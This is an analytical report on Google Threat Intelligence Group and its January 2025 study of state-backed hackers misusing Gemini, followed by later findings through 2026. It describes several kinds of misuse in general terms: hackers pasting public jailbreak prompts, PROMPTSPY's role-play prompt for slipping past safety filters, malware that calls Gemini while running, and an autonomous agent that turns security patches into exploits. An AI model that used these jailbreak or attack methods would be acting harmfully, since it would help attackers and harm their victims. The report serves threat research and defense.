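# Google Threat Intelligence Group: its leaders and its January 2025 report on the misuse of Gemini

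## How Google's threat intelligence group was formed and who leads it

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks government-backed hackers, online propaganda campaigns and serious cybercrime. It grew out of two older teams. One was the intelligence staff of Mandiant, a security company known for investigating break-ins, which Google bought in 2022. The other was the Threat Analysis Group (TAG), Google's in-house unit for spotting state-backed attacks on the company and its users. Sandra Joyce runs Google's threat intelligence organization, and John Hultquist is GTIG's chief analyst.

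In January 2025 the group published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (Google, 2025), a study of how state-backed hackers and propagandists had used Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Other companies had already reported on misuse of their own AI products. But GTIG complained that much of the wider debate rested on theoretical research, whereas it could look at what known hackers had typed into a real product. The study concluded that the hackers were working faster but had gained no new abilities. Google (2025) presented a November follow-up, which described a change for the worse, as an update to the January study.

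### What a threat intelligence team does

Threat intelligence is the work of finding out who is attacking whom, how and why, and giving defenders findings they can use. For example, Google's *Hybrid Russian Espionage and Influence Campaign Aims to Compromise Ukrainian Military Recruits* (2024) describes a case from autumn 2024 in which a Telegram channel and website called "Civil Defense" offered Ukrainians software for sharing the locations of military recruiters. GTIG's analysts found that people who installed it with Google's Android malware scanner switched off also got malware. The map of recruiters was a decoy, and a single user had added all its markers on the same day. The channel also asked visitors to send in videos of recruiters behaving unfairly, which the analysts took to be material for propaganda against mobilization.

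The analysts judged that a Russian group was probably behind it and provisionally labeled the group UNC5812 ("UNC" is short for "uncategorized"). They added its websites and files to Safe Browsing, Google's service for warning people away from dangerous pages. They also told the Ukrainian authorities, who blocked the site nationally. The analysts published the web addresses and file fingerprints so that other defenders could search their networks for them.

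That operation mixed two activities that GTIG usually counts separately. An *APT actor* (for "advanced persistent threat") is a government-backed hacking group, whether it aims to spy or to destroy. An *IO actor* (for "information operations") tries to sway online audiences through coordinated deception, such as networks of fake accounts.

Analysts divide a hack into a sequence of steps called the *attack lifecycle*. GTIG's version has seven steps. The attackers research a target (reconnaissance), prepare a malicious tool (weaponization) and get it to the victim, often through a deceptive email (delivery). They then use a weakness to run the tool (exploitation), set it up to stay on the victim's system (installation) and control it remotely (command and control). Finally, they do what they broke in to do, such as copying out files (actions on objectives). In January 2025, GTIG used these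 steps to sort the hackers' requests to Gemini.

Two more terms recur in the group's writing on AI. A *jailbreak* is a prompt meant to make an AI model do things its developers trained it to refuse. A *zero-day exploit* is an attack method that uses a software flaw the maker does not yet know about or has not fixed, so the victim has no update to install.

### Two teams and a slow merger

TAG sent the warnings that told Google users a state-sponsored hacker was trying to get into their email, according to the notes to Scaling Laws' *Shane Huntley on Countering Digital Threats at Google* (2022), a podcast episode with the team's director. The threats it handled ranged from attempts to steal cryptocurrency to coordinated influence campaigns. Huntley, a cofounder of TAG, had joined Google in 2010 from the Australian government. Under him, the team tracked more than 270 government-backed groups,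 according to iThome's *Shane Huntley*, a conference biography.

Mandiant learned about the same groups by selling help to organizations they had hacked. Kevin Mandia founded the firm in 2004 as Red Cliff Consulting and renamed it Mandiant in 2006. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Mandia told reporters in 2024 that the company had taken up threat intelligence to understand attacks and build software that would stop them sooner. He also wanted to know who was responsible, because he believed that technology alone would not solve the problem and that somebody had to hold nations and people accountable. The security company FireEye acquired Mandiant in December 2013. In 2021, FireEye sold its products business and renamed the remaining company Mandiant.

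On March 8, 2022, Google announced that it would buy Mandiant for $23 a share in cash, about $5.4 billion in all (Google, 2022). The deal closed on September 12, and Mandiant became part of Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services to other organizations. In *Google + Mandiant*, Google Cloud's chief executive, Kurian (2022), promised to keep the Mandiant brand and wrote that Mandiant's intelligence arm had staff in 22 countries and customers in 80.

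The date when the two intelligence teams merged is harder to establish, because Google does not appear to have announced it. In May 2024 Eric Doerr, a vice president of engineering at Google Cloud Security, described the Google and Mandiant intelligence teams as fully integrated, in CRN's *Google Cloud Unveils Threat Intelligence Offering* (2024). Later that month Mandia announced that he would step down as chief executive on May 31 and become an adviser. In his letter to staff, which appears in CRN's *Kevin Mandia Stepping Down As CEO At Google-Owned Mandiant*, he gave progress on the integration as one reason. From then on Joyce and Jurgen Kutscher, the head of Mandiant's consulting business, reported directly to Kurian. But Joyce was also to keep running "Mandiant Threat Intelligence", so the old unit still had its own name.

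The earliest firmly dated use of the new name is in the October 28, 2024 post about the Ukrainian recruits. In it, Google described the group as "consisting of" TAG and Mandiant and said the group had discovered the campaign in September. Nikkei Asia's *Google's Approach to Security in the Age of AI*, an account of a talk by Huntley, gives his employer as Google Threat Intelligence Group and may be older, but it is undated. The name was slow to catch on. In its coverage of the Ukrainian case, CyberScoop credited the research to "Google's Threat Analysis Group and Google-owned Mandiant", as if they were two separate organizations.

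Google has described the group's makeup in different ways. The October post put all of Mandiant inside GTIG. The January 2025 report included only Mandiant Intelligence, alongside TAG. Google's product notes from that August, *Ransomware data leaks dashboard, Multi-tenancy, Elastic/QRadar/Splunk integrations and more* (2025), described GTIG as "formerly Mandiant Intelligence" and left out TAG. The January version fits best with what has happened since, because Mandiant's investigators still work under the Mandiant name. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) counts more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations by the firm in 2025 and treats GTIG as a partner.

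### What each side brought

The argument for joining the teams is that each had information the other lacked. Investigators inside a victim's network can reconstruct what the intruders did there, including which account they used first, what they installed and which files they took, but only at organizations that noticed a problem and called for help. A team inside Google can see attackers registering accounts, sending deceptive emails and renting computing power on Google's own services, even before anyone has complained. It loses sight of them once they move to services that Google does not run.

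An operation in February 2026 shows both kinds of evidence. GTIG, Mandiant and outside partners acted against a suspected Chinese espionage group, then labeled UNC2814, that GTIG had tracked since 2017. Google's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026) reports that the group targeted telecommunications companies and governments in dozens of nations. Decipher's *Google Disrupts 'Prolific, Elusive' China-Linked Actor* (2026) reports that the researchers found 53 victims. Google also shut down every Google Cloud project it had linked to the attackers. A security firm without a cloud business could have found the victims, but it would have had to ask someone else to shut down the projects.

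The January 2025 study relied mostly on Google's own data. GTIG tracks hacking groups by technical traces, such as the infrastructure they use, and can match those traces to activity on Google's platforms, including Gemini. The method therefore depended on already knowing the hackers, which GTIG did from years of tracking by both parent teams.

### Two sets of names until 2026

The parent teams each had their own names for the threat groups they followed, and they kept using those names long after they began publishing together. Google started to replace both sets of names only on July 24, 2026, nearly four years after the Mandiant deal closed. In *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026), GTIG explained that the two schemes had developed independently and that the merged group needed a single tracking system. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Google was adding another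 naming scheme to the industry but removing two.

Under the new rule, each group gets a two-word name. The first word is unique to the group. Analysts prefer a word from earlier public reporting, but if there is none, they generate one at random to avoid bias and then vet it. The second word gives the group's category, which for state-backed groups is the country (CASTLE for China, ION for Iran, NEPTUNE for North Korea and RELIC for Russia), while criminal groups get COMET.

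| Attributed to | Earlier names | Name from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | APT42, CALANQUE | CALANQUE ION |
| China | APT41 | SPIRE CASTLE |
| China | UNC2814 | DARK CASTLE |
| Russia | APT44, FROZENBARENTS | SANDWORM RELIC |

GTIG is gradually renaming the groups, starting with several dozen of the most active. It still gives new clusters of activity a provisional UNC number.

The joint publications show that the two teams worked together before 2026, so the late date suggests that merging their records was harder than merging their staff. GTIG cautions that a hacking group as defined by one company seldom matches another company's definition exactly, because no two organizations see the same evidence. TAG and Mandiant probably had the same difficulty, since they had defined these groups using very different evidence.

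### The product with nearly the same name

Google also sells a subscription service called Google Threat Intelligence, without the "Group". Google launched it on May 6, 2024, at the RSA security conference in San Francisco (Potti and Joyce, 2024, *Introducing Google Threat Intelligence*). A company's security staff can look up hacking groups, suspicious files and web addresses, and use Gemini to search and summarize the material. The data come from Mandiant's more than 1,100 investigations a year, signals from the 4 billion devices and 1.5 billion email accounts Google protects, and VirusTotal, a Google-owned database to which over a million users submit suspect files and links.

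GTIG is a staff of analysts, and the product, Google Threat Intelligence, is one outlet for their findings. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Joyce's title contains the product's name. She signed a November 2025 column as "vice-president, Google Threat Intelligence", while TechRadar's *China has completed their journey to cyber superpower* (2025) gives her title as vice president of Google Threat Intelligence Group. The connection also matters when judging GTIG's reports, because its findings about threats help advertise a service that Google sells against them.

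### Sandra Joyce and John Hultquist

Joyce worked in intelligence and mission support at Battelle Memorial Institute from 2003 to 2015, working directly with government agencies, according to *Sandra Joyce*, a page from Crane NXT, on whose board she sits. In 2015 she moved to Mandiant, then called FireEye. As executive vice president, she oversaw the collection, analysis and publication of intelligence, as well as government relations and public policy, according to Aspen Digital. She joined Google when it acquired Mandiant in 2022, at first as head of Mandiant Intelligence. She now manages the whole operation, a job that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Sandra Joyce* describes as overseeing threat research activities and operations. She is also a retired US Air Force Reserve officer.

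Hultquist is an analyst and US Army veteran who worked on cyber espionage and information operations for the US government and then in the private sector. He led the cyber espionage practice at iSIGHT Partners, an intelligence firm, where his team uncovered the Russian hacking group best known as Sandworm, according to a SecureWorld speaker biography. The 2026 naming system kept the word Sandworm for the group. FireEye later bought iSIGHT, which brought him into Mandiant and eventually into Google. Hultquist also founded two security conferences, CYBERWARCON and SLEUTHCON, and teaches at Johns Hopkins University, according to Google's *John Hultquist*.

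Google has published less about the chief analyst's responsibilities. He specializes in new threats in cyber espionage and often explains the group's findings to the press. He was still GTIG's chief analyst on November 17, 2026, when Mancini (2026) quoted him in The Hill in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*. The evidence that Joyce still leads Google Threat Intelligence is slightly less recent. *Sandra Joyce*, Google's speaker page for a 2026 event, and Crane NXT both list her in that post, but neither page has a date from the last months of the year.

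Huntley, who ran TAG, stayed on after the merger. The program for a 2026 security conference lists him as GTIG's chief technology officer (iThome, *Shane Huntley*), so the group's senior leadership includes someone from each of the teams that merged. Kimberly Goody was head of intelligence analysis and production in February 2025, when she discussed the group's work on the podcast episode *EP211 Decoding the Underground* (2025).

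The group lost staff below the leadership level in June 2026, during job cuts at Google Cloud. Andrew Kopcienski, a principal intelligence analyst, wrote on LinkedIn that he had lost his job along with "a lot of other great folks" at GTIG. Google had not confirmed the cuts when Business Today published *Google Cloud cuts jobs across cybersecurity division* (2026), and the number of analysts who left is unknown.

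## What the January 2025 report examined and found

GTIG published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* on January 29, 2025. It came out alongside policy recommendations and an essay on national security by Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, and Google's *AI and security* (2025) presents all three as a set. Google credits the study to GTIG and names no individual authors, so there is no basis for attributing it to Joyce or Hultquist.

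### How GTIG got its data

GTIG matched Gemini users to hackers and propagandists it already tracked, then examined those users' prompts to learn how each group was using AI in its operations and whether any of this was a new kind of attack. Analysts used a language model to help with the analysis, but Google does not explain which parts the model handled or how anyone checked its output.

The findings concern use of the Gemini web application, which anyone can open in a browser. GTIG did not report on requests that outside software sends directly to Google's models. A few passages draw on other evidence, such as posts on criminal forums and the groups' use of AI tools from other companies.

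GTIG refers to "the period of analysis" without giving dates. In TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, a Google spokesperson said that the research took place over the course of 2024. The prompts may not cover the whole year, though.

The report's most serious omission is that it does not give the number of prompts GTIG reviewed, the number of accounts behind them or the rate at which Gemini refused requests. Readers therefore cannot convert its percentages into counts. GTIG attributes three quarters of all influence-related prompts to Iran, which could be a few hundred prompts or many thousands.

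GTIG gives counts for only four countries, which add up to at least 42 hacking groups and 15 influence groups. SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs* uses the first total. The Hacker News' *AI for Cyber Operations* (2025) combines the two and reports over 57 groups. Both figures omit hacking groups from other countries, though GTIG found hacking groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini. If each of the other countries had just one, there would be about 60 hacking groups, not counting influence groups.

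### What the hackers asked for

| Country | Hacking groups using Gemini | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Over 10 | Research on defense organizations and known software flaws; phishing material |
| China | Over 20 | Research on targets; scripting and troubleshooting, often for use inside a network after a break-in |
| North Korea | 9 | Research on companies and web hosting; coding help; job applications |
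| Russia | 3 | A handful of coding tasks |

Iranian groups used Gemini more than anyone else, even though China had roughly twice as many groups using it. One Iranian group, APT42, accounted for more than 30 percent of Iranian hackers' use. The Hacker News notes that in May 2024 Mandiant had described APT42 posing as journalists and event organizers to get close to its targets. The group's requests to Gemini suited that approach. It looked up individual defense and policy experts, generated text on cybersecurity themes, tailored material to a US defense organization and asked for translations into fluent English.

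GTIG is inconsistent about what APT42 mostly did. In its summary, it describes APT42's focus as phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant malware. Later it states that "the majority" of APT42's efforts went into researching publicly known software vulnerabilities. GTIG may have meant the majority of a narrower category, but without prompt counts, nobody outside Google can tell.

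APT42 also asked for help with training material on how offensive security teams can use AI. GTIG took this as a sign that the group was studying how to use AI in attacks. Other Iranian requests had little to do with hacking. They concerned satellite jamming, anti-drone systems and Israeli missile defenses, which would interest a military intelligence office.

GTIG compared the Chinese groups to an IT administrator trying to save time. The groups asked how to manage user accounts, read system logs, move large files and fix errors in scripts. An administrator needs to do all of this, but so does an intruder inside a company's network who wants to reach more of its machines or copy out its data. Chinese groups also researched the US military, American IT providers and publicly available information about US intelligence personnel. In one case they wanted the internet domain names of targets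 in eight countries, most of them government agencies.

Two requests from Chinese groups failed. One group could not get Gemini to help it reverse-engineer Carbon Black, a security product that watches computers for signs of intrusion. APT41 asked about the systems Gemini runs on, including their network configuration, and received only details already public.

North Korean groups researched companies in 11 sectors and 13 countries. Google had already detected and disrupted phishing and malware campaigns against some of these companies by the same group that researched them. This is one of the few places where GTIG connects a prompt to an operation. It usually infers a request's purpose from who made it. The North Korean groups also asked about South Korean nuclear power plants, and Gemini gave them facts they could have found with a search engine.

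Their coding requests had mixed results. One group asked several times for a program to record from a webcam, and the analysts suspected that the group was frustrated with the answers. Another wanted code to detect whether a program was running on a virtual machine, a technique malware authors use to avoid examination by security researchers. Gemini gave that group short snippets that performed simple checks.

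Russian hackers barely used Gemini, and most of what they did with it looked harmless. One group asked for help rewriting publicly available malware in another programming language, adding encryption to some code and understanding how a piece of malicious code worked. GTIG did not know why the Russians used it so little and offered three possible reasons:

- They may have stayed off Western platforms so that nobody could monitor them.
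- They may have used Russian AI products, or models running on their own computers.
- They may have preferred another Western company's model.

If the second or third explanation is right, Russian hackers could have used AI heavily throughout 2024 without appearing in GTIG's data. The low figure is evidence that Gemini was unpopular with these groups, but only weak evidence that they had little interest in AI.

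### The North Korean job applications

One North Korean group used Gemini to apply for jobs, drafting cover letters and work proposals, looking up average salaries and asking about openings on LinkedIn. It also asked about exchanges with overseas employees. GTIG acknowledged that many of these topics would be common for anyone looking for work.

They were suspicious because of a scheme that investigators already knew about. Thousands of North Koreans use false identities to get remote IT jobs at foreign companies and send their wages to the regime. According to GTIG, the scheme has affected hundreds of US-based companies. In a later criminal case, described in the US Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, two Americans ran "laptop farms" that made employers believe their new hires were in the United States.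 That operation placed workers at more than 100 US companies, used the stolen identities of at least 80 people and brought in over $5 million. *DPRK IT Workers Expanding in Scope and Scale* (Collier, 2025), a GTIG post, warns that employers risk espionage, data theft and disruption, and describes growing activity in Europe.

A safety filter that looks only at the content of a request could not detect this misuse, because a cover letter for a North Korean operative reads like anyone else's. Refusing to write cover letters would also deny help to millions of honest applicants. GTIG could recognize the misuse only because it had already matched the user to a North Korean group. Even then, it called the connection to the scheme "likely" and did not report tracing any of the letters to an actual job.

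GTIG applied the same reasoning to a Chinese group that wanted help with Impacket, a programming toolkit for working with network protocols. Many people use Impacket legitimately, but GTIG judged from what it knew about the group that its purpose was malicious.

Sorting by user has a drawback too, because hackers also use chatbots for ordinary things. GTIG's group counts include any tracked group that used Gemini, whether or not the use helped an attack. In April, Joyce (2025) was careful to write in *Data-driven insights into AI and cybersecurity* that groups from more than 20 countries had "accessed" Gemini. That figure includes the Russian groups, whose use was mostly benign.

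Besides Gemini, GTIG had seen North Korean IT workers using accounts on two writing tools that could make up for weak English. The workers also had accounts with Data Annotation Tech, a company that hires people to train AI models.

### What the propagandists asked for

The influence groups used Gemini to research topics, write and translate text, and look for ways to reach more people.

Eight Iranian groups produced three quarters of the influence-related prompts. They used Gemini to translate news-style articles, explain particular phrases and make their English sound native. Some had it rewrite existing text about immigration and crime in a chosen tone. Others asked for headlines and hashtags that would make people click, or text that would rank well in search results. One request was for a report critical of Bahrain.

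Three Chinese groups used Gemini, and one of them, DRAGONBRIDGE, accounted for about three quarters of their activity. GTIG calls DRAGONBRIDGE the most prolific influence actor it tracks, but it produced no more than about a fifth of the total prompts, since Iran accounted for at least three quarters. The group mostly used Gemini for research, for example on American and Taiwanese politics or the features of different social media platforms. It used Gemini to write articles in only a handful of cases.

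DRAGONBRIDGE had been posting YouTube videos with AI-generated news presenters since at least 2022 and continued through 2024, but the videos did not attract significantly more engagement from real viewers. GTIG gives no comparable measure of whether anybody read or believed the text that influence groups produced with Gemini.

Four Russian groups make up the rest. Half of their activity came from KRYMSKYBRIDGE, which has ties to a consulting firm that works for the Russian government. About 40 percent came from people associated with organizations once controlled by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late oligarch. The Russian government quickly closed his openly run influence businesses after his mutiny in June 2023, according to earlier Google research, but parts of the network evidently kept working. The other groups, including the actors behind the Doppelganger campaign, accounted for about a tenth.

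The Russian influence groups took an unusual interest in AI itself, asking about tools for building chatbots and for connecting software to language models. GTIG thought the groups might want to run AI on infrastructure they control. That would fit its second explanation for why Russian hackers avoided Gemini.

### Refusals and failed jailbreaks

In nearly all of the activity, people asked AI to help with their own work. GTIG also looked for attempts to make an AI system carry out the attack itself, for example by instructing an agent to find a user's private data and send it out, but saw no original or persistent ones.

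The jailbreak attempts were crude, and in a handful of cases hackers copied a publicly posted jailbreak prompt and added their own request at the end, such as basic instructions to create malware. Others reworded a refused request or sent it again. GTIG reports that none of these attempts got past Gemini's safety controls. One hacking group received harmless code for converting data between formats, but Gemini refused its follow-up request. The group then tried a different public jailbreak to get a tool for flooding websites with traffic. Gemini refused again, and the group abandoned the session.

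Hackers also failed to get Gemini's help with attacking Google's own products, such as phishing Gmail users and getting around the checks on new accounts. In this context, GTIG wrote that Gemini "did not produce malware" or anything else plausibly useful in a successful malicious campaign. The sentence makes more sense as a statement about these attempts than about the whole study, which is how TechTarget quotes it. The broader claim is hard to defend because GTIG itself describes APT42 using Gemini to write and edit phishing material, and North Koreans receiving code to detect virtual machines.

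Alex Delamotte, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told TechTarget that many requests useful to attackers never triggered Gemini's safety controls. She gave the example of Chinese groups that had Gemini write code for reading Windows logs. Such code is not malicious in itself, so attackers can save a lot of time without asking for anything forbidden. Delamotte otherwise found that GTIG's results matched what she and other researchers had seen.

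This makes it difficult to say how much the safeguards achieved. GTIG claimed only that they restricted content that would have enhanced attackers' capabilities "as observed in this dataset". Google soon made a stronger claim in *New AI, cybercrime reports underscore need for security best practices* (Venables and Kiel, 2025), which said that the safeguards had prevented hackers from using Google's AI for more disruptive purposes. That may be true, but to judge it, a reader would need to know how often hackers made dangerous requests and how often Gemini refused them.

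Criminals can avoid the need for jailbreaks by looking for a model that supposedly has no restrictions. In 2023 and 2024, GTIG saw a growing number of advertisements on underground forums for such models, such as FraudGPT and WormGPT. GTIG did not report testing whether they worked as advertised.

### The main conclusion

GTIG concluded that hackers and propagandists were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities". AI let them work faster and produce more, but it was not the "game-changer" some people made it out to be.

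GTIG compared the help AI gave skilled hackers to that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, toolkits that security professionals use to test a client's defenses by attacking them. Metasploit comes with a large collection of ready-made attack code, and Cobalt Strike helps testers control machines they have broken into. Real attackers use both to avoid building everything themselves. GTIG thought less skilled hackers could also use AI to learn, develop tools more quickly and adopt existing techniques.

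GTIG never defined "novel capabilities". It came closest in a statement to TechTarget, where it explained that the hackers had been researching publicly known techniques and previously reported flaws. By that standard, a capability is novel only if nobody had it before. If a beginner used Gemini to carry out a well-known attack for the first time, that would count as a productivity gain, even though the beginner had gained a new ability.

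GTIG also based its conclusion only on the Gemini prompts of groups it already tracked. In those prompts, it saw no sign that the groups had generated novel attack methods. Some of the coverage presented this as a finding about what hackers could do. Lazzaro (2025), for example, wrote in *Google’s Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn’t unlocked new attacks* that hackers had not been able to generate such methods with Gemini.

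Other companies reached similar findings with different data. SC Media cites a 2024 report by Microsoft and OpenAI that described state-backed hackers from the same four countries making limited, experimental use of ChatGPT. Sergey Shykevich of the security company Check Point told TechTarget that his team was also seeing attackers use AI mainly to streamline daily work, and was seeing no sophisticated or new malware.

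In Google's *AI and the future of national security*, Walker used the result to argue for changes in US policy. He wrote that "the defenders are still ahead — for now" and called on the US government to support American AI companies through trade and export policy, buy technology faster and cooperate more closely with industry on cyber defense. GTIG thought the language models of the time were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities "on their own", but expected the threat to change as hackers adopted newer models and AI agents.

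## Whether attackers gained speed or new abilities

GTIG's January 2025 conclusion depends on the difference between a productivity gain, which lets attackers do what they already do faster, more cheaply or more often, and a novel capability, which lets them do something they could not do before. The difference is clear in extreme cases. A spy who has Gemini polish an English email saves some time, while a hacker whose AI model finds a previously unknown way into a program gains a new ability.

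Many cases are harder to classify. A beginner who uses AI to carry out a well-known attack for the first time gets only a productivity gain by GTIG's standard, but can now steal from people they couldn't have stolen from before. Many beginners could become far more dangerous in this way without anyone recording a novel capability.

Many would-be criminals could not afford a specialist, or did not know one, so the lower price of AI help lets them carry out attacks they otherwise could not. This weakens one defense of GTIG's standard, that a beginner could always have paid an expert. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, takes roughly that view in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), where he says that AI lowers the cost, for small criminal groups, of work that might once have required a specialist.

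Speed can also let attackers do things they otherwise couldn't. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, and customers remain exposed until they install it. An attacker who can turn the fix into a working exploit in a day instead of a month can use the same technique to break into many organizations that would have updated by the end of the month.

An increase in volume can also amount to a new ability. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a North Korean group, APT45, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known software flaws and check whether attack code for them worked. Each request was routine, but GTIG thought the resulting arsenal would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance", which is close to saying that the group could not have had it otherwise.

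### The argument behind the January 2025 conclusion

GTIG did not lay out its reasoning formally, but it amounts to this:

1. The Gemini prompts that GTIG examined represent how attackers were using AI.
2. Those prompts show attackers getting only routine help.
3. Gemini refused the requests that would have given them new abilities.
4. Therefore the AI models of the time were unlikely, on their own, to bring attackers breakthroughs.

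The weakest step in the argument is from Gemini users to attackers in general. GTIG looked at how groups it already knew used one web application, and it could only guess whether the Russian groups were running their own models. It has since caught another group, UNC6508, running an open-source model inside its victims' cloud systems, according to Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals*. UNC6508 is linked to China and targets American medical, academic and military research. Running the model there gave the group free computing power and avoided the records a commercial AI service would have kept.

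The choice of groups mattered as much as the choice of product. GTIG's most striking cases from 2026 involve criminals, or an operator it has not linked to any known group. A study that starts from a list of state-backed hackers would probably have missed these cases even if they had involved Gemini.

GTIG's defenders can reply that other companies found much the same thing. The 2024 report by Microsoft and OpenAI makes it unlikely that ChatGPT was giving attackers far better help than Gemini was, but OpenAI also sees only its own users, so its report is weak evidence about models running in private. Check Point's agreement is more useful because a security company sees the attacks themselves. If hackers had secretly used AI to develop new kinds of attack in 2024, investigators should have come across the results, whichever model the hackers used, but Check Point saw no sophisticated or new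 malware.

The claim that the prompts show only routine help is also open to doubt, because prompts show what a hacker asked for but seldom what the hacker did with the answer. Someone who collects enough of the harmless-looking answers Delamotte described may become able to carry out an intrusion they couldn't before, and GTIG would have counted all of this as productivity.

GTIG did not disclose how many prompts it examined, so it is hard to know how much weight to give its failure to find anything worse. If analysts check 300 randomly chosen prompts and find no dangerous breakthrough, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at the 95 percent confidence level. If they check 30,000 and find none, the upper limit falls to about 1 in 10,000.

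Google judged Gemini's refusals using records that only Google could read, and it had an obvious interest in reporting that its safeguards worked. But GTIG has since published several findings that reflect badly on Gemini, which a company set on hiding its product's failures would not have done. In February 2026 Google described HONESTCUE, malware that connects directly to Gemini to generate code for the next part of an attack. In May it described PROMPTSPY, an Android program that sends Gemini a description of what is on the victim's screen and receives instructions on where to tap. PROMPTSPY's built-in prompt gives Gemini a harmless role to play to get past the safety filters.

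The January finding about refusals also may not extend to these two programs, because they contact Gemini directly and the January study covered only people typing into the web application. Other companies' safeguards were not reliable either. Google found that Xanthorox, an underground service that claimed to have its own model, was passing requests to jailbroken commercial models.

Gemini prompts alone could not have established what attackers in general were able to do with AI. But the people investigating real attacks were not seeing breakthroughs either, so the January conclusion has more support than the prompts alone gave it. Google's *AI risk and resilience* still describes attackers in early 2025 as using generative AI primarily to be more productive. GTIG had limited its claim to the models then available, which were soon out of date.

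### What the AI Threat Trackers found

Since November 2025, GTIG has published follow-up reports called AI Threat Trackers roughly once a quarter. They draw on Gemini, Mandiant's investigations of break-ins and GTIG's wider research. Part of the change in findings since January 2025 may therefore come from GTIG looking in more places. AI models also improved greatly over the same months, and the published findings are not enough to separate the two effects.

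In November 2025, Google reported the first malware it had seen that calls an AI model while running. Ordinary malware carries its instructions with it, which helps security software recognize it. Programs such as PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL could instead have a model write or disguise code as they ran. This was a new ability, but GTIG called it "still nascent", so the report was better evidence that attackers were experimenting than that they had become better at breaking in.

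The hackers in Google's February 2026 case studies mostly gained speed. They were using AI to research targets faster and to build trust with victims before deceiving them. They were only "beginning to show interest" in AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. GTIG also reported more attempts to copy AI models by asking them huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. This is a way of stealing AI, and it is weak evidence about whether AI makes people better hackers.

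As of May 2026, attackers had gained both speed and new abilities. Criminals planning a mass attack had a zero-day exploit that GTIG believed they had developed with AI, though not with Gemini. The exploit bypassed the second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, on a popular tool for managing computers, but the attacker still needed a valid password. GTIG alerted the software's maker and may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit. GTIG had described the 2024 activity as research into known techniques and flaws, and this was the first of its cases that clearly went beyond that.

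How much the AI contributed is less certain. Google had "high confidence" that a model helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it. Most of the evidence was in the exploit code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the program, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw. GTIG also argued that the flaw was a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, which AI models detect better than traditional scanning tools do. A human expert reading the vulnerable software's code could have found it too, so the criminals may have gained an ability that others already had.

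**September 2026.** A financially motivated attacker broke into an organization's cloud system and, in less than six hours, planned, built and ran a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials from other organizations. A group of AI agents managed the scanning, fixed errors and changed internet addresses to avoid being blocked. According to CyberInsider, GTIG found the speed and independence significant, but not the techniques. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that attacks on this scale usually come from larger groups with more resources. If this group was small, it had gained an ability that a little more effort would not have given it.

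At that point GTIG had still not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system to discover and exploit zero-days against real targets. One China-linked espionage group had tried to build an agent that could examine a target and decide what to do next, but had not succeeded. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* that GTIG saw an incremental shift.

GTIG's November 2026 findings showed that attackers had gained both speed and new abilities. GTIG found a system it named exploit_agent on a server that the operator had left exposed. The system compared the code of popular web applications before and after each security fix, worked out what the fix had repaired, then wrote and launched an exploit. It repeated this continuously, using several AI models, some of them running locally. Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the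 first fully automated AI cyberattack* that GTIG's analysts believed no earlier attack had been run by AI from start to finish.

The individual tasks were old. Hackers have long compared software versions to find out what a fix repaired, which is easier than finding a zero-day because the fix shows them where to look. GTIG had not previously seen a system do all the tasks in sequence without waiting for a person. Because the November case involved flaws that had already been fixed, it did not contradict GTIG's September statement, which concerned zero-days. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes the September statement as covering autonomous attacks in general, which makes the change over those two months look larger than it was.

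It is also unclear how well exploit_agent worked. The server held data stolen from victims, so the operator had broken in somewhere. The data suggested a particular interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. But Google did not disclose how many organizations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Some AI-written exploits failed, and the tools tended to leave obvious traces. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used on many websites, fixed two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and many were probably AI-generated.

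Otto also reports that GTIG counted 22 zero-days exploited by attackers in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. One would expect such a rise if AI were helping attackers find new flaws, but the count does not separate flaws found with AI from the rest, and one month is a short period.

The January conclusion has held up better for propaganda. In May Google reported that AI had brought no breakthrough capabilities to influence campaigns, and it still held that view in September, according to Morris in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. The scale of these campaigns may be changing. In November GTIG described a contractor using Gemini to help build a system designed to run more than 100,000 social media accounts. That is a large productivity gain if the system works, but the planned number of accounts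 is not evidence that real people would pay attention to them.

### Stage 5 and "without human involvement"

GTIG summed up its November findings by placing the threat at Stage 5 on a scale of AI use in attacks. Mancini defines Stage 5 as AI models carrying out multiple steps of the attack lifecycle, with at least one human operator involved. The stages are separate from the seven steps of the lifecycle. Mancini does not define the other stages, but the Stage 5 definition suggests that the scale measures how much of an attack the AI performs, with lower stages presumably covering help with single tasks.

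The same article quotes Google's announcement, which describes attackers using AI to scan software updates, identify the flaw and build an attack "all without human involvement". This description appears to contradict a stage that includes a human operator.

The two statements are about different parts of the operation. Google's phrase covers the work between the publication of a fix and the attack. A person still had to set the system up, as exploit_agent's files show. Riley reports that they include a comment in Russian with instructions for the installer to enter the access keys for the AI models "right here, not in the chat". That person presumably also obtained the keys and had some use in mind for the stolen data. Costello's description was more exact than Google's. He told Information Age that the system could go from a published fix to an attempted break-in "without a person steering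 each step".

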